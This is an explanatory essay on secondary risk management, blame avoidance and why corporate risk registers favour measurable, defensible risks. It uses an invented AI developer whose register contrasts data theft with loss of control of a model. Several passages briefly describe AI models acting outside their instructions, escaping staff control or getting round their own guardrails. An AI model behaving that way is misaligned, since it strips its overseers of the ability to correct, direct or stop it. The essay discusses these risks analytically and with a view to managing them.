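# Secondary risk management and why corporate risk registers favour defensible, measurable risks

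## What a risk register is and why its contents might be biased

A risk register is an organization's internal list of things that could go wrong. An entry usually has a description, scores for how likely the event is and how much damage it would do, the name of the person responsible for it (the "owner"), and the measures planned against it ("mitigations"). Companies, government departments and construction projects keep registers, and boards and senior managers consult them when deciding which risks deserve money and staff.

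If a chemical plant leaks, the harm to its neighbours is the primary risk, and the lawsuits, fines and blame that the company and its staff face are the secondary risk. Michael Power, professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, uses the term "secondary risk management" for the work organizations do to protect themselves against blame, liability and lost reputation.

His idea gives reason to suspect that registers fill up with risks that are familiar, easy to score and easy to defend to an auditor, while vaguer and possibly more serious risks get a thin entry or none. Artificial intelligence is a hard case for registers because some of the worst harms people discuss are also among the hardest to describe.

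### The form of an entry

In *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) set out a risk register template for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. Each row has a number, a priority, a description, a category, a likelihood, an impact and an "exposure" rating that combines likelihood with impact. Other columns give the response, its cost, the owner and the current status. Quinn and colleagues want the description to be a short scenario with a threat, an asset, a method and a result. In their example, construction work severs an unprotected fibre-optic cable and a firm loses access to its financial systems. Longer explanations go into a separate record, so the register stays a summary.

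In the register for a whole enterprise, Quinn and colleagues score financial, reputation and mission impact in separate columns. Their sample entry is a staff shortage caused by retirements, which scores low on reputation and medium on mission, and which a named person in human resources owns. They define cybersecurity risk broadly enough to cover damage to individuals, other organizations and the nation, but their register has no separate column for harm to people outside the enterprise. An assessor can still record such harm under mission, if protecting people is the mission, or indirectly through the fines and bad press that follow.

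This reflects a disagreement about what the word "risk" means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, the general standard for organizations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. An injured bystander therefore counts under Guide 51 even if nobody ever traces the injury to the company, while under ISO 31000 the bystander counts if the company's objectives include not injuring bystanders.

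Public bodies also use the ISO 31000 definition. The UK government's *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, guidance for departments and agencies, defines a "principal risk" as one that can seriously affect the organization's performance or reputation. An annex lists thirteen example categories, including legal, financial, people and reputational risk, but only the description of property risk mentions harm to the public. Elsewhere the guidance tells departments to reduce risks to the public to a tolerable level, so the omission probably reflects the list's purpose more than indifference to public harm.

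### Two entries at an invented developer

Larkfield is an invented company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. Its risk register includes the theft of customer data and the loss of control of one of its models.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. Misalignment raises the chance of losing control, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, but either can occur without the other. Staff may catch a misaligned model early and correct it. And Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people can lose control through AI-driven disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control. They define control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably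 achieve them.

Definitions of loss of control also differ in scope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on severe scenarios, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) also counts temporary losses. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date" and said it covers a very wide spectrum. In the broadest sense, a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails counts as loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that a search of writing on AI, and then of defence, aviation and nuclear safety, found no definition that policymakers could use.

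This is a practical nuisance for Larkfield because the same three words in the description column could justify opposite scores. Under the broad definition, they describe something that happens often and usually does little damage, while under the severe one they describe something of unknown likelihood and enormous damage.

| Field | Theft of customer data | Loss of control of a model |
|---|---|---|
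| Description | An attacker uses a stolen staff password to copy customer records | A model in internal use acts outside its instructions and staff cannot reliably stop it |
| Likelihood per year | 10%, from past incidents at Larkfield and similar firms | Estimates among staff differ widely |
| Financial impact | $30 million in fines, claims and repairs | No agreed upper limit |
| Owner | Head of information security | Disputed between the research and safety teams |
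| Response | Encryption, access reviews, insurance | Monitoring, tests before use, limits on the model's access |

The contrast is deliberately stark and is not evidence of anything. A real developer may well have found an owner and a score for the risk in the right-hand column. People are working on the problem. According to *Signals in the Noise*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has proposed warning levels from 0 to 5 for loss of control.

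### Before and after mitigation

Risk managers score the same risk at several points. Inherent risk is the level that would exist if the organization did nothing. Current risk accounts for the measures already in place. Residual risk is what remains after the planned response.

Without any protection, Larkfield might expect a 30% chance per year of losing $40 million to data theft, an exposure of $12 million a year. Encryption and better password rules reduce this to a 10% chance of a $30 million loss, or $3 million a year. Larkfield then buys insurance that would pay $20 million of any loss, which cuts the company's own share to $10 million and the residual exposure to $1 million a year.

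Encryption made the customers safer, but the insurance cut the remaining figure by two thirds without making them any safer. This is a reason to ask whose risk has fallen when reading any residual score. Ziosi and colleagues make this distinction by reserving "mitigation" for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. They exclude transferring or accepting a risk, which ISO 31000 allows as ways of treating one.

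### From a manager's desk to the board

The UK government guidance divides risk management into three "lines", a model that many companies also use. Managers who run an activity identify its risks and are responsible for them. Specialists in risk and compliance advise the managers and monitor what they do. Internal auditors, who are independent of both, evaluate whether the arrangements work. An audit and risk committee then examines the result for the board, which decides how much risk the organization is willing to take.

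Larkfield's data theft entry fits this routine well. Its security team proposes the entry, the risk specialists compare it with similar ones, and an auditor can check whether the encryption is switched on. The auditor has much less to check in the loss-of-control entry. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that internal audit has developed its methods since the 1930s, whereas independent assurance for the most advanced AI remains largely confined to narrow technical questions.

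Entries then move up through the organization, and most do not reach the top. In the process that Quinn and colleagues describe, risk officers group similar entries from lower registers, convert them to common definitions and scales, and promote those they judge to matter at the next level. At the top they compile an enterprise register and draw from it a shorter risk profile of the most significant risks. Executives may see only a top ten. They may also replace the scores they receive with their own judgement of likelihood and impact, so a risk with a low score can stay on the list if somebody senior cares about it.

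Converting risks to common scales helps managers compare unlike risks, such as a staff shortage and a flood. Quinn and colleagues therefore encourage organizations to express risk in money wherever feasible, in support of "defensible prioritization", and the UK government guidance holds that "some form of measurement is necessary". But an entry without a figure is at a disadvantage each time somebody merges and ranks the lists, and Larkfield's loss-of-control entry goes through this more than once. The formal remedy is horizon scanning, in which a board looks for emerging threats outside the ordinary scoring. Evidence is needed to show whether boards use it to bring in risks that the scoring has dropped.

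A finished register is thus the product of many small decisions. In *The everyday life of risk management*, Power describes how staff produce the "facts" of organizational risk through spreadsheets and related documents. He draws on case studies, presented at a workshop in 2014, in which a risk map can strengthen different groups' commitment to a project but can also become a distraction that encourages mere compliance.

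### What outsiders can read

Three kinds of document bear on the question, and they differ a good deal in what they can show.

Internal registers are the direct evidence, but nearly all are confidential. Outsiders see them when a researcher negotiates access or when an inquiry publishes them after a failure. A register shows which risks were kept, how staff scored them and who owned them. It does not show risks that nobody proposed or that a manager talked a colleague out of including, unless drafts and minutes also survive. Power warns that hindsight may exaggerate the faults of risk management, and this applies to registers that surface after a disaster. A risk score that looks far too low after an explosion may have looked reasonable beside the others on the list.

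Frontier safety frameworks are public documents in which developers of the most capable AI systems set out which severe risks they assess and what they will do when a model reaches certain thresholds. Providers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) commit to adopting such a framework for their models' "systemic" risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control. Its presence in a signatory's framework is therefore weak evidence that the company would have listed it unprompted.

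The risks a framework leaves out can be more informative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework whose developer left misalignment off its list of risk domains "because of its exploratory nature". The assessors scored this justification at 10%. The company put in writing that it had set a risk aside for being hard to pin down, which an internal register would seldom record. But frameworks don't show how a company ranks loss of control against data theft or a lawsuit, because they cover only severe risks, and they don't usually contain scores to compare. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers mostly use capability thresholds, meaning levels of performance that trigger safeguards, instead of estimates of likelihood and severity.

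Risk factors are statements in securities filings of things that could harm the value of an investment. Quinn and colleagues note that US companies with publicly traded shares typically describe information security in the risk factors of their annual and quarterly reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. These reports cover many companies and years, which makes them well suited to counting. Because risk factors concern harm to the investor, they inherently lean towards secondary risk. Lawyers and executives also weigh informing shareholders against keeping sensitive facts from competitors. A long passage on AI shows that a company thought disclosure prudent, but not that anyone inside has assigned the risk an owner or a budget.

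### The claim in four premises

The suspicion about registers is really a chain of separate claims:

1. Organizations and their staff have reason to manage risks to themselves.
2. A risk enters a register more easily, and stays there longer, if somebody can name it, score it, own it and mitigate it.
3. Effort spent on the risks in the register comes at the expense of others.
4. Misalignment and loss of control do badly on the first two counts: preparing for them gives a company and its managers little protection against blame, and they are hard to name, score, own and mitigate.

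The premises can fail independently. A company with no interest in protecting itself from blame might still have a register that leans towards data theft, because its staff know how to score that risk. A lopsided register therefore doesn't prove defensiveness, and showing blame avoidance requires evidence of motive, such as interviews or changes in wording after legal advice. If the premise about displaced effort fails, the bias may be real but matter little. Larkfield, for example, could have a poor entry for loss of control but a large, well-funded team working on that risk that never looks at the register.

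The premise about misalignment and loss of control is the one most likely to become outdated, because it depends partly on how well these risks can be measured and partly on the law. A regulator that demands an assessment gives managers a defensive reason to write one.

Data theft might rank first in a risk register simply because it is common, costly and preventable. Showing that the ranking is biased would require an independent estimate of the harm from each risk, and no agreed estimate exists for loss of control over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that expert opinion on its likelihood varies greatly. Most of the available evidence therefore bears on individual premises of the argument for bias and does not test the overall ranking.

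### Standing bias and drift

The claim that registers lean towards defensible, measurable risks at any given time is easy to confuse with the claim that they lean further towards such risks every year.

Suppose Larkfield's register had 20 entries in 2023, two of which concerned harm to people outside the company. If it has 40 entries by 2026 and four concern such harm, the share is still one in ten, so any bias is unchanged even though the number of these entries has doubled. If only two of the 40 concern such harm, the share has halved, which is drift.

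A researcher can show a standing bias using a register from a single date if there is something to compare it with, such as the risks that staff proposed and managers rejected, or an independent assessment of the same activities. To show drift, the researcher needs successive versions of one register with stable definitions, and some way to tell whether the company's habits or its circumstances changed. A company that adds ten privacy entries after a new privacy law may be becoming more defensive, or it may simply be responding to a new obligation.

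The records for such a study could exist. Ziosi and colleagues say that a register should document the methods behind it and the changes between versions. Quinn and colleagues suggest a yearly review in which staff archive entries that no longer matter and check the archive for risks that have returned. An archive with dates and reasons would show which risks were removed and why.

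## Risks to others and risks to the organization itself

In *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to accountants in London, Power (2004) claimed that the balance between primary and secondary risk management was shifting across society, with marked growth in the secondary kind. He expanded the argument that year in a pamphlet of the same title for the think tank Demos. He started with auditors, the people he knew best, but applied the claim to insurers, teachers, doctors and governments as well as companies.

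### How auditors came to count their own losses

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the people who rely on them, such as shareholders. The primary risk is that the accounts are seriously wrong. From the 1980s, audit firms divided "audit risk" into risks from the client's business, including weaknesses in its own checks, and risks from the audit itself, such as the chance that a sample of invoices misses the bad ones. Power observes that, over time, firms also came to count the money and reputation they themselves could lose.

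Risks to others and risks to the organization call for different responses. An auditor worried about errors in a doubtful client's accounts assigns more people to the audit, while one worried about lawsuits can refuse the client. Refusing the client protects the firm but not the client's shareholders, who still need an auditor. Power lists client selection as one sign of the shift towards secondary risk management. He thinks it is sensible for any one firm but worries about the profession as a whole, because society gave accountants a monopoly on auditing and expects them to manage the risk of errors in accounts on behalf of others.

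His evidence for the timing is thin. He looked through twenty years of *Accountancy* and *Accountancy Age* before throwing them out, and he calls his observations impressionistic. Risk became a regular subject only from the mid-1990s, and in the late 1990s he found more and more about risks to professional partnerships. Trade magazines can show what accountants talked about, but not how they divided their working hours between the two kinds of risk.

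### Internal control goes public

Internal control means the checks an organization runs on itself, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment. Power dates the boom in risk management to 1995, the year Barings bank collapsed. In Britain, the Turnbull report on internal control influenced schools, universities, hospitals and charities as well as the companies it was written for. In the United States, Congress responded to the collapse of the energy company Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 requires directors to evaluate their controls over financial reporting and auditors to give an opinion on whether the controls work. According to a seminar that Power cites, the US securities regulator expected a fifth of these opinions to carry reservations.

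He gives several reasons for the spread. Good controls let an organization buy less insurance. Regulators found it cheaper to rely on a company's own systems than to write detailed rules. After each scandal, governments also asked for more reporting. BSE, the cattle disease, became partly a question of farm management systems, and the murders by the doctor Harold Shipman became partly a question of how to register and monitor doctors.

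Power accepts that societies have to organize in the face of danger, but he objects to what happens to people inside the organization. Controls produce documents with people's names on them, so staff begin to worry about being seen not to comply and spend less time on the danger itself. He distinguishes this defensiveness from caution. A trader, for example, could take enormous risks and still have immaculate paperwork.

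### Brent Spar and Andersen

In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of Brent Spar, an old oil installation, at sea. Campaigners organized a boycott of its petrol stations, which hit the company hardest in Germany. Yet calculations had shown that disposal at sea would do the least environmental harm of the available options. In Power's account, Shell's mistake was failing to explain this to the public.

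Accountants learned from the collapse of Andersen, Enron's auditor, that the actions of a few employees could destroy a whole firm, because markets took those actions as a sign of what the other employees were like. But the collapse followed a serious primary failure, since investors had relied on accounts that were wrong. Brent Spar is better evidence that secondary risk can arise independently of primary risk, though only if Shell's environmental calculation was right.

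Power points out that a minor regulatory fine can lead to much larger losses if newspapers and courts take it up, and the organization seldom controls whether they do. A small fine may therefore deserve an entry in the risk register, even though accountants habitually ignore small sums. If anything might damage a reputation, there is no obvious point at which to stop managing risks.

### Sensible for each person, harmful in sum

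References for students show how the damage could build up. A frank reference helps the employer but exposes the writer to a complaint, so each writer has reason to be a little blander. Once most references are bland, employers learn little from them and pay consultants to run searches instead. A single frank writer can't restore the system but still risks a complaint. Power expected the same pattern under new money-laundering rules, where the press predicted that lawyers and accountants would send the police more reports simply to protect themselves.

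He therefore does not blame the individuals. Their personal incentives differ from their employer's, but it is rational for both to defend themselves. No person or organization gains by being the first to stop, so his remedies depend on political support. He also doubts that liability law is the main cause. He thinks changing the law would have only a small effect, because defensive habits have become part of how organizations work.

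The mechanism is plausible, but Power does not measure the harm in the lecture. He concedes that the rules are individually reasonable and that professions used to escape scrutiny too easily. Someone who remembers that period may accept bland references in exchange for more accountable doctors.

### What *Organized Uncertainty* changes

Power developed the argument in a book, *Organized Uncertainty*, and summarized it in 2007 in *Risk & Regulation*, the magazine of the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation (CARR) at the London School of Economics. In the lecture, Power describes risk management as mostly a defence against demanding customers, courts and newspapers. The book places more emphasis on where the form of that defence comes from.

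He answers that standards and guidelines supply ready-made designs, and an organization that adopts them can present itself as well controlled. He writes that risk committees did not exist ten years earlier and had since become mandatory. He accepts that a committee may be a rational response to danger in a particular case, but not that danger explains why committees appeared everywhere at once. He finds the underlying logic "more defensive and legalistic" than the talk of enterprise and opportunity suggests.

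In a review of Power's book, Magne (2011) quotes Power's explanation that organizations want to show they have done everything reasonable "because of fear of institutional sanction". They show this through documents that an auditor can follow, which matter more than any outside inspection.

A risk officer at Larkfield, the invented AI developer, could therefore fill in a standard template in good faith and still produce a defensive register.

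Magne finds the argument hard to dismiss but regrets the lack of field studies. He also objects that most of the material comes from finance, where the problems of measuring risk seem very different from those in food production or heavy industry. Power became more critical still in *The risk management of nothing* (2009), concluding that the security offered by enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of an organization's risks in one system, is at worst illusory. If so, a register may fail to protect even the organization that keeps it.

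### What counts as a secondary risk

A secondary risk is the possibility that an organization or its staff will suffer damage because other people hold them responsible for a harm or failing. The damage comes through somebody's judgement, such as a court's verdict, a newspaper's criticism or a manager's decision to dismiss someone. If a company's chemical plant explodes, the compensation the company owes the neighbours is a secondary loss. The cost of rebuilding is an ordinary business loss, because the company would have to pay it even if nobody blamed the company.

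Whether work counts as secondary risk management depends on its aim, so the same work can also reduce the primary risk. A company that repairs a valve because it fears a lawsuit also makes the valve less likely to fail.

Several neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with this one. Larkfield's entry for the theft of customer data shows how they differ.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary risk | Harm to the people the organization should protect | Criminals use customers' records for fraud |
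| Secondary risk | Damage from being held responsible | A fine, a lawsuit, the dismissal of the head of security |
| Reputational risk | Loss of other people's good opinion | Customers leave because they distrust the company |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after the response | Thieves may still get past the encryption |
| Secondary risk in project management | A new risk created by the response | A monitoring contractor gains access to the records |

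Power sometimes writes "secondary or reputational" as though the two risks were the same. They overlap heavily, but a company can pay damages without losing anyone's esteem. An organization can also lose esteem without doing harm, as when a university drops in a ranking because others improved. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity*, which uses English universities as its illustration, traces reputational risk to outside bodies that evaluate and rank organizations.

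Reputation also varies with the audience. At a conference that CARR reported on in 2007, Dan Carpenter described how critics attacked the US Food and Drug Administration for approving medicines too slowly. Other people saw the delays as a sign of scientific rigour. A single score for "reputation impact" does not show these differences between audiences.

Residual risk can be of either kind, as Larkfield's insurance showed.

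The project-management sense of secondary risk is closer to what *From risks to second-order dangers in financial markets* (Holzer and Millo, 2004) calls the unintended consequences of risk management systems. The bland references that Power complains about are an example. Their writers are responding to the risk of a complaint, and the response creates a new risk that an employer hires the wrong person.

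### Hard cases

Power himself raises the most serious objection to the distinction. Some firms own little of value apart from their good name, so protecting their reputation means protecting their main asset, and primary and secondary risk appear to be identical. He agrees that it is completely rational for a firm with valuable brands to manage its reputation. But he replies that secondary risk management "remains an issue for individual organizational actors" who expect to suffer badly if they are blamed.

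This keeps the distinction for the staff but largely gives it up for the firm. A stronger reply would distinguish risks by who gets hurt. When an audit firm approves false accounts, its partners may lose the value of their reputation and investors may lose their savings. If the firm settles one investor's complaint in secret, it protects its reputation but leaves the other investors uninformed. The objection succeeds where no outsider is at risk, as when a fashion house fears that people will find its designs dull. It also succeeds under the ISO 31000 definition if the firm's only objective is to keep its good reputation.

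Suppose Larkfield sends a regulator an incident report two weeks late and is fined $50,000. The fine is a secondary loss, since the regulator has held the company responsible for the delay. The delay also created a primary risk if the regulator would have used the report to warn other companies about a flaw, because it exposed their customers, but it harmed nobody if the regulator already knew what the report said. In either case, the risk register would list a late filing, a likelihood and $50,000.

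The definition gives its strangest result for very large disasters. Suppose Larkfield is worth $2 billion and courts make it pay for any harm it causes until its money runs out. One accident has a 1% chance per year of causing $200 million of harm to other people. Another has a 0.01% chance per year of causing $200 billion.

| | Smaller accident | Larger accident |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to others per year | $2 million | $20 million |
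| Most Larkfield could pay | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Larkfield's expected payment per year | $2 million | $200,000 |

The larger accident is ten times worse in harm to others, but a tenth as important when measured by what Larkfield would have to pay. Larkfield would pay nothing after a catastrophe that left no courts, newspapers or regulators, so its secondary risk from that event would be zero.

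Larkfield's managers still have a strong reason to care about such a catastrophe, because they would die or lose everything along with everyone else, even though nobody would be left to blame them. They may also face secondary risk beforehand, if a journalist or regulator discovers that the company ignored the danger. Fear of that discovery could lead the company to add a catastrophic risk to its register, although it would encourage visible preparation more reliably than effective preparation.

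### Risk colonization

Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006), in *A theory of risk colonization*, apply a similar distinction to regulators. They distinguish societal risks, which are threats to members of society and their environment, from institutional risks, which are threats to regulatory organizations or to the legitimacy of their rules and methods. They use "colonization" to describe how the idea of risk takes over more and more of what regulators do.

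Regulation always falls short because budgets are limited, companies disobey, responsibilities are split between agencies and rules have unintended effects. Rothstein (2006) points out in *Colonised by Risk* that weak oversight can leave such failures hidden. In the early 1990s, for example, controls against BSE in British abattoirs went unenforced, and this came to light too late. Closer scrutiny exposes failures, and each one threatens the regulator that should have prevented it. Better oversight therefore increases institutional risk even if regulators perform no worse than before.

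Regulators find it useful to describe their work in terms of risk. A regulator that promises only to keep the chance of an accident low can say after one happens that it never expected to prevent them all, whereas a promise of safety would have been broken. Rothstein traces the growth of formal risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency and Britain's Health and Safety Executive in the 1980s to pressures of this kind. Agencies later applied the same language to probation, mental health care and children's social care, which people had not usually thought of as risk problems.

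A low risk estimate is a limited defence after a disaster. Robert Kaye noted in his write-up of the 2007 conference that a regulator which adopts a risk-based approach still has to answer for its choice of model and priorities.

In the second stage, the two kinds of risk begin to reinforce each other. Regulating a societal risk exposes the regulator to institutional risk, and managing that institutional risk changes which societal risks the regulator notices. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, developed a category of "societal concerns" for matters it considered well managed but that made the public anxious, such as children's activity centres. The agency now treated public anxiety as something to measure and respond to in its own right. Responding to that anxiety can bring new activities under regulation, where new failures can come to light.

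Rothstein's article also describes defensive reactions that don't match the facts. Some local authorities removed hanging flower baskets although there had been no accidents. Caesarean sections became more common although legal claims against the National Health Service had fallen. He treats these as signs that organizations can misjudge institutional risk, much as the public can misjudge danger. The caesarean figures are weak evidence by themselves, because doctors and patients may have had other reasons to prefer the operation.

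Neither Rothstein nor Power thinks that the world has simply become more dangerous, and both notice that officials use the word "risk" to prepare the public for failure. But Power's lecture starts with organizations and professionals of every kind who face more demanding clients, courts and newspapers. Rothstein's colonization theory starts with regulators and attributes the pressure on them to demands for coherence, transparency and accountability, which expose the limits of what any regulator can do.

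Power's main fear is that defensive work distracts people from the primary risk. Rothstein, however, accepts that it can help, for instance when fear of criticism pushes a regulator to make sounder decisions. On his account, a scandal can bring a neglected danger into a register and keep it there, so the pressure that fills registers with trivial entries could also add serious ones.

He presents the theory as an idealized model in which every gap in regulation has to be recorded and explained. Real oversight is patchier, and he expects the language of risk to spread unevenly across fields. Two regulators with the same habits could therefore keep quite different registers because one attracts more scrutiny.

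### Risk translation

*Organizing Risk* (Hardy, Maguire and colleagues, 2020), a research review that Power co-wrote, describes "risk translation", in which the meaning of a risk changes as people deal with it. A wet floor in a shop is a danger to customers, who might slip, but it can also become a legal risk for the shop. A lawyer may then be responsible for it as well as a cleaner.

One danger can create many organizational risks at once. Bisphenol A, a potentially toxic chemical used in consumer products, was originally a risk to consumers' health. Hardy and colleagues report that it became a regulatory risk for manufacturers, a reputational risk for retailers and campaign groups, an operational risk for regulators and a professional risk for scientists. Each group could manage its own risk without any of them being responsible for the health risk as a whole.

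Risks can also be transferred from institutions to individuals. Governments that once shared the costs of unemployment, illness and old age among all citizens have shifted more of those costs to the people affected. Officials may then treat people who cope badly as a source of risk to others. Secondary risk management is therefore only one possible result of transferring a risk.

Accounting standards appear to favour risks to the organization over risks to others. At the 2007 conference, Joni Young, an accounting researcher, observed that the risks that count in these standards come from outside the company and threaten its economic health. Risks that the company creates for people other than its shareholders tend to be left out.

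The wording of an entry in a risk register can turn a risk to others into a risk to the organization. If Larkfield's chatbot gives some users dangerous medical advice, a safety engineer might write "users follow wrong advice and are injured", with the number of injuries as the impact. A lawyer might write "claims arising from medical outputs", with the expected cost of claims as the impact. Both descriptions are accurate, but the engineer's points towards changing the chatbot, while the lawyer's can also be closed with a disclaimer or an insurance policy. A disclaimer may protect users too if it warns them away from bad advice. But if claims stop because users have signed away the right to sue, the lawyer's risk score falls while the number of injuries stays the same.

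## Blame avoidance and what is safe to write down

The engineer and the lawyer who word Larkfield's chatbot entry differently may both be protecting themselves. An engineer may later have to explain why nobody acted on a danger she recorded, or why she didn't record it. Political scientists call it "blame avoidance" when people choose actions, words or procedures to reduce their chance of being blamed.

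The idea of blame avoidance comes from the study of elected politicians. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that they care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, pass decisions to others, find scapegoats or abandon an unpopular position for a popular one.

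Leaving a risk off a register is a small-scale way of keeping an awkward subject off the agenda. But managers don't face voters, and companies also reward success. Larkfield's head of product may gain more from a successful launch than she would lose from a failed one. Weaver's argument fits risk managers better, since they rarely get credit for preventing accidents.

### Three strategies applied to one entry

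Christopher Hood, a professor of government at Oxford, extended the argument to executives, middle managers and front-line staff. A University of Cambridge notice of a 2010 lecture by Hood describes blame as the risk "that matters most in politics and bureaucracy". *The Blame Game* (Hood, 2011) groups the ways of avoiding blame into presentational, agency and policy strategies. All three could be used on Larkfield's entry for loss of control.

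| Strategy | What people change | On the loss-of-control entry |
|---|---|---|
| Presentational | How others see the harm, or their own part in it | The author renames the risk "unexpected model behaviour" |
| Agency | Who holds formal responsibility | The research and safety teams hand the entry to a joint committee |
| Policy | What the organization does, and by what routine | Managers adopt a rule that every entry needs a financial estimate, so nobody has to reject this one |

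Each change could also have an innocent explanation. The new name may be more accurate, the committee may know more than either team, and the rule may keep the register to a readable length. Hood thinks the motive does not always matter, because a new advisory board can deflect blame and improve an organization at the same time. But Boerbaitz, reviewing *The Blame Game*, considers motive a weak point in the method. Researchers can rarely observe what officials intended, and the consequences of a reorganization usually fit more than one intention.

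Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, suggest comparing fields in which officials face much blame with fields in which they face little, to see whether protective arrangements are more common where blame is more likely. A researcher with access to risk registers could similarly check whether controversial risks have shared owners more often than obscure ones.

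Hinterleitner and Sager also separate what officials do before a harmful event from what they do after it. Before the event, officials can still change routines and reassign responsibility, while similar moves during a scandal lack credibility. Registers therefore give managers an opportunity to protect themselves early. However, an official who hands a task to somebody else also gives up the credit if it goes well. A junior risk officer who lacks the authority to reassign an entry can still soften its wording or leave it out.

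Blame requires people to perceive a harm and hold someone responsible for it. According to Hinterleitner and Sager, harm is more noticeable when it is concentrated and immediate, and responsibility is clearer when few people are involved. A data breach at Larkfield would have identifiable victims, a date and a clear person to hold responsible, the head of information security. A gradual loss of control involving several teams might have none of these, at least until it became severe.

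Shared ownership can also push a risk towards people poorly placed to handle it. Hood and Rothstein, in *Business Risk Management in Government*, warn that organizations eager to limit their liability may shift risks onto whichever body is politically weakest. At Larkfield, that body might be a small safety team that cannot stop a launch.

### How often managers protect themselves

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They called a decision defensive if a manager thought one option was best for the organization but chose another for self-protection. They asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

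The managers also gave examples, 35% of which were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates. One manager kept a senior colleague despite expecting him to harm the team, and parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Another 19% were about pressure from superiors, such as when a manager hired an internal candidate over a better-qualified outsider. Most managers did not consider legal consequences an important reason, whereas fear of litigation is a major reason doctors give unnecessary tests and treatments.

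If Larkfield's managers resemble these officials, one of them might drop loss of control from the register to avoid an argument with the head of research, without thinking about the courts. Researchers who look only for lawyers' edits would miss this kind of removal.

Artinger and colleagues believe their figures are probably too low. Managers received the invitation from their superiors, and a superior who expected embarrassing answers could fail to pass it on. Managers with a grievance may have been keener to reply, though, which would bias the figures upwards. The question about a defensive "component" is also looser than the definition. Some of the examples look more like inertia, such as keeping a poor IT supplier because nobody made the effort to find a better one. None of the examples they quote concerns a risk register.

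Defensive decisions were less common in teams that treated errors as something to learn from. The correlation was −0.31, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation between managers and does not show cause. A later experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organization. Managers made more defensive decisions when they lacked both psychological safety, the sense that they could admit mistakes without punishment, and a leader who behaved authentically. Having such a leader made up for a lack of safety, but made no further difference where managers already felt safe.

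A defensive decision can also be reckless, as with Power's trader. The 2018 survey article gives the example of a manager who buys an investment he thinks is overvalued because everybody else is buying it. If the price falls, he can point out that many others made the same decision. A risk manager who copies competitors' registers has a similar defence if the shared list turns out to omit something.

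### When having to justify a judgement improves it

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify a judgement to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces people's biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) identified 266 accountability experiments published up to 2016, several of which used auditors as subjects.

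*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* describes an experiment that supported three predictions about how people respond to accountability. Uncommitted people who knew their audience's views moved towards them. Uncommitted people who did not know the audience's views thought more flexibly and anticipated objections. People who had already committed themselves to a position spent most of their effort defending what they had said.

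All three reactions could occur at Larkfield. If the risk officer knows that the chief executive considers loss of control far-fetched, she has reason to give it a low score. If she expects questions from an outside reviewer whose opinions she doesn't know, she has reason to look for gaps in her list before he does. But if the board approved last year's register without the entry, she may look for reasons why the omission was right. Staff usually revise an old register instead of starting a new one, so many of them begin with earlier decisions to defend.

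Accountability can change what people think or only what they say, according to a National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts. Government Executive (2017) describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people adopt their audience's position and return to their own when the audience has gone. A risk that suddenly appears in the register after a change of chief executive may therefore be one that staff had worried about for years.

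Most of this research took place in laboratories, but Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, asked staff of several advertising agencies to take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. The participants were professionals, but the meeting was a simulation, and advertising leaves more room for taste than engineering does.

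Reviewers can judge people by their results or by how they reached their decisions. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour judging the process, and points out blind spots in that research. Judging by results hardly works for rare disasters. If a risk has a 1% chance of occurring while a manager is in the job, ignoring it will look like good judgement in 99 cases out of 100. A reviewer who examines how the manager compiled the register can find the omission every year. But a manager judged on process also has reason to produce impressive paperwork, which is the defensiveness Power complains about.

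### The entry as evidence

Hood and Rothstein warn that a "risk assessment paper trail" can become "a procedural defence for lack of substantive action", though they do not count cases. Such a defence is appealing because, after a data breach, Larkfield could show investigators a dated register entry with an owner and a record of its encryption work, and argue that it had taken the danger seriously.

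The same entry can hurt the company. Rules differ between countries, but someone suing a company for negligence generally has to show that it could have foreseen the harm. In the United States, the claimant can usually obtain relevant internal documents before trial, and a register entry written before the accident is good evidence that the company knew about the danger. Some American courts can also award punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish, against a company that knowingly disregarded a serious risk.

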